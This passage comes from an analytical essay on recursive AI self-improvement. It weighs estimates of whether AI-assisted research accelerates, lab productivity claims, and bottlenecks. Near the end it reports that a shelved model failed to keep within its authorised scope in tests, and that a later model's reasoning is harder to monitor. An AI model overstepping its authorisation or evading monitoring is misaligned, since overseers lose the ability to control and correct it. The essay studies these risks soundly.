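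- **Physics and resources set limits.** The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.
- **Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** The best chips of 2022 had 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but it is hard to believe that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

The argument from ideas is weaker than it looks, because r can be greater than 1 even when ideas get harder to find. In one of Thorstad's own examples, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the research effort needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold. An eighteenfold rise is about four doublings, so r was about 5. If chips could have designed their successors, and doubling the transistors had doubled the research, their progress would have accelerated.

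But extra transistors don't do research, so the argument about intelligence matters more. Thorstad points out that chess and Go programs have gained rating points at a steady rate while their computing power grew exponentially. A defender can answer that the rating scale causes part of this effect. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds. This reply doesn't apply to weather forecasting, where Thorstad reports the same pattern. An explosion depends on how much more research a better model does, which neither chess ratings nor transistor counts measure.

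Two economists at METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, considered several ways an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and computing power. They do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Thorstad would not accept this as an answer, since he argues that failing to rule out such growth isn't enough. He and the economists are asking different questions, because someone who has to prepare for an explosion needs to know whether it is possible, while someone who predicts one needs positive evidence.

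None of Thorstad's objections involves a gap between designs. A bottleneck comes closest, because growth can resume once somebody removes it.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

The two METR economists and seven others wrote a September 2026 paper (Cunningham et al.) that tries to measure the loop as it runs now. The paper drops the assumption that a model twice as capable does twice the research. In the loop, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help people find better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if progress would keep accelerating with the same number of people and amount of computing.

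Their measure of algorithms is efficiency. If efficiency doubles, half as much computing is enough to train an equally good model. The loop then sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

1. The return to research, which is r for efficiency. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1.
2. The rise in Epoch's index when efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7 (the number e). This is about 6.5 points.
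3. The proportional increase in research effort that one extra point on the index brings.

The third number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Nobody has measured it well. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive by the time of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026. The economists compare this with early 2025, when any benefit was uncertain, and count a rise of 16 points between the two dates. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain.

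The product is then about 0.56. If people and computing stayed fixed, each doubling of efficiency would take about 35% longer than the one before, so progress would gradually slow. Cunningham and colleagues stress that this is a rough calculation and that the benefit per point is probably rising.

Small changes in the inputs can reverse the result. The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, because a METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. However, one of the listed estimates puts efficiency growth at tenfold a year, not threefold. With research effort still tripling, r would then be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so a 9% gain would be enough. But research effort may also have grown faster, which would lower r. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models grew a hundredfold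 in six months.

Even a loop that sustains itself for a while can stall. Suppose training a model involves two procedures that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. The total cost can't fall by more than half, however much AI improves that procedure. Progress would then come in spurts, slowing whenever the neglected procedure made up most of the cost and speeding up again when somebody improved it.

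In a record of scores, a spurt that follows the removal of a bottleneck would look exactly like a crossed barrier. The laboratories could tell the difference from their failed attempts, because improving one component leaves a model working about as well as before if the obstacle is a bottleneck, but makes it work worse if the obstacle is a gap between workable designs.

Better algorithms may also be useless without more computing power. Some improvements help only large models, so a laboratory that stopped buying chips might keep finding better algorithms without being able to benefit from them. This would be a shortage of resources, which more chips would fix.

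The easiest improvements may also run out first. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but reaches only the low ones. METR has tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, people had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, with each 1% gain taking about 16 hours of work. That comes to some 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. METR gave six AI models a version that people had already improved many times, and they improved it only a little further. This was a hard starting point because the easy improvements had already been made, but laboratories that want better models than today's start from a similar position.

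### What laboratories report about their own research

The companies themselves publish most of the evidence on how much research AI does, and outsiders can rarely check it. Anthropic has released the most figures:

- Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before it released a preview of its coding agent, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.
- The amount of code that each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
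- In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

Writing code is only part of research, so these figures are compatible with a much smaller gain in speed. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and Claude does 80% of it instantly, the researcher saves 40% of the time and works 1.7 times as fast, which is within the range METR's survey found. The figure on research decisions is more relevant to whether there is a barrier, because a leap to a distant design depends on such judgement.

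OpenAI also reports heavy use of coding agents by its researchers. A company chart reproduced in Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, shows the median researcher's spending on them rising from close to zero in February 2026 to about $600 a day by late August. Spending measures effort rather than results, since a researcher can spend $600 on attempts that fail. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, making it the company's first publicly released model with that rating (InfoCity, *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*, 2026).

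In a November 2026 video for investors, released before Anthropic sold shares to the public, co-founder Tom Brown also said that moving Claude to a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months. He said that in 2026 a Mythos model got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help. This is impressive engineering, but the port reproduced a working model on other hardware, and the engineers could easily check whether it worked.

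Brown also said that the gains from the company's improvements to training multiply, so two improvements that each make training four times as efficient together make it sixteen times as efficient. This matters for barriers because a search in the NK model gets stuck when changes interfere with one another. If most improvements combine this way, the parts of a training method depend on one another very little. However, Brown was trying to sell shares, and a laboratory keeps the improvements that combine well and drops the rest, so its successes don't show how often changes clash.

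### GPT-6.1 Astra

A successor can also fail despite being capable enough. In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

Models' conduct does not seem to decline steadily as they become more capable. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the previous model was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to respect restrictions and stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI also found that it responded more safely to dangerous requests. By the company's own tests, conduct improved with one new model and was unacceptable in the next.

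OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after the report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that the new model scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. If the shelved model marked a barrier, OpenAI got past it quickly.

An unacceptable model between two acceptable ones resembles a small gap, but consecutive version numbers don't mean that the models differ only gradually. The failure could also come from a training mistake unrelated to the model's intelligence. Nor does the release of GPT-6.2 Astra prove that it behaves better than the unacceptable model. InfoCity reports that OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests, so stronger safeguards may have made a similar model acceptable.

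Nothing suggests that GPT-6.1 Astra had stopped working as a mind. Its makers declined to release it because of what it did with its abilities. This is a motivational defeater in Chalmers's sense, except that the motives were the makers' rather than the model's, so a laboratory that didn't share them could have continued.

OpenAI could refuse this successor because its tests revealed the problem. eWeek reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, even though the model scored better on conduct. If models' reasoning keeps getting harder to monitor, a laboratory could build a successor with the wrong aims and not find out in time to stop.
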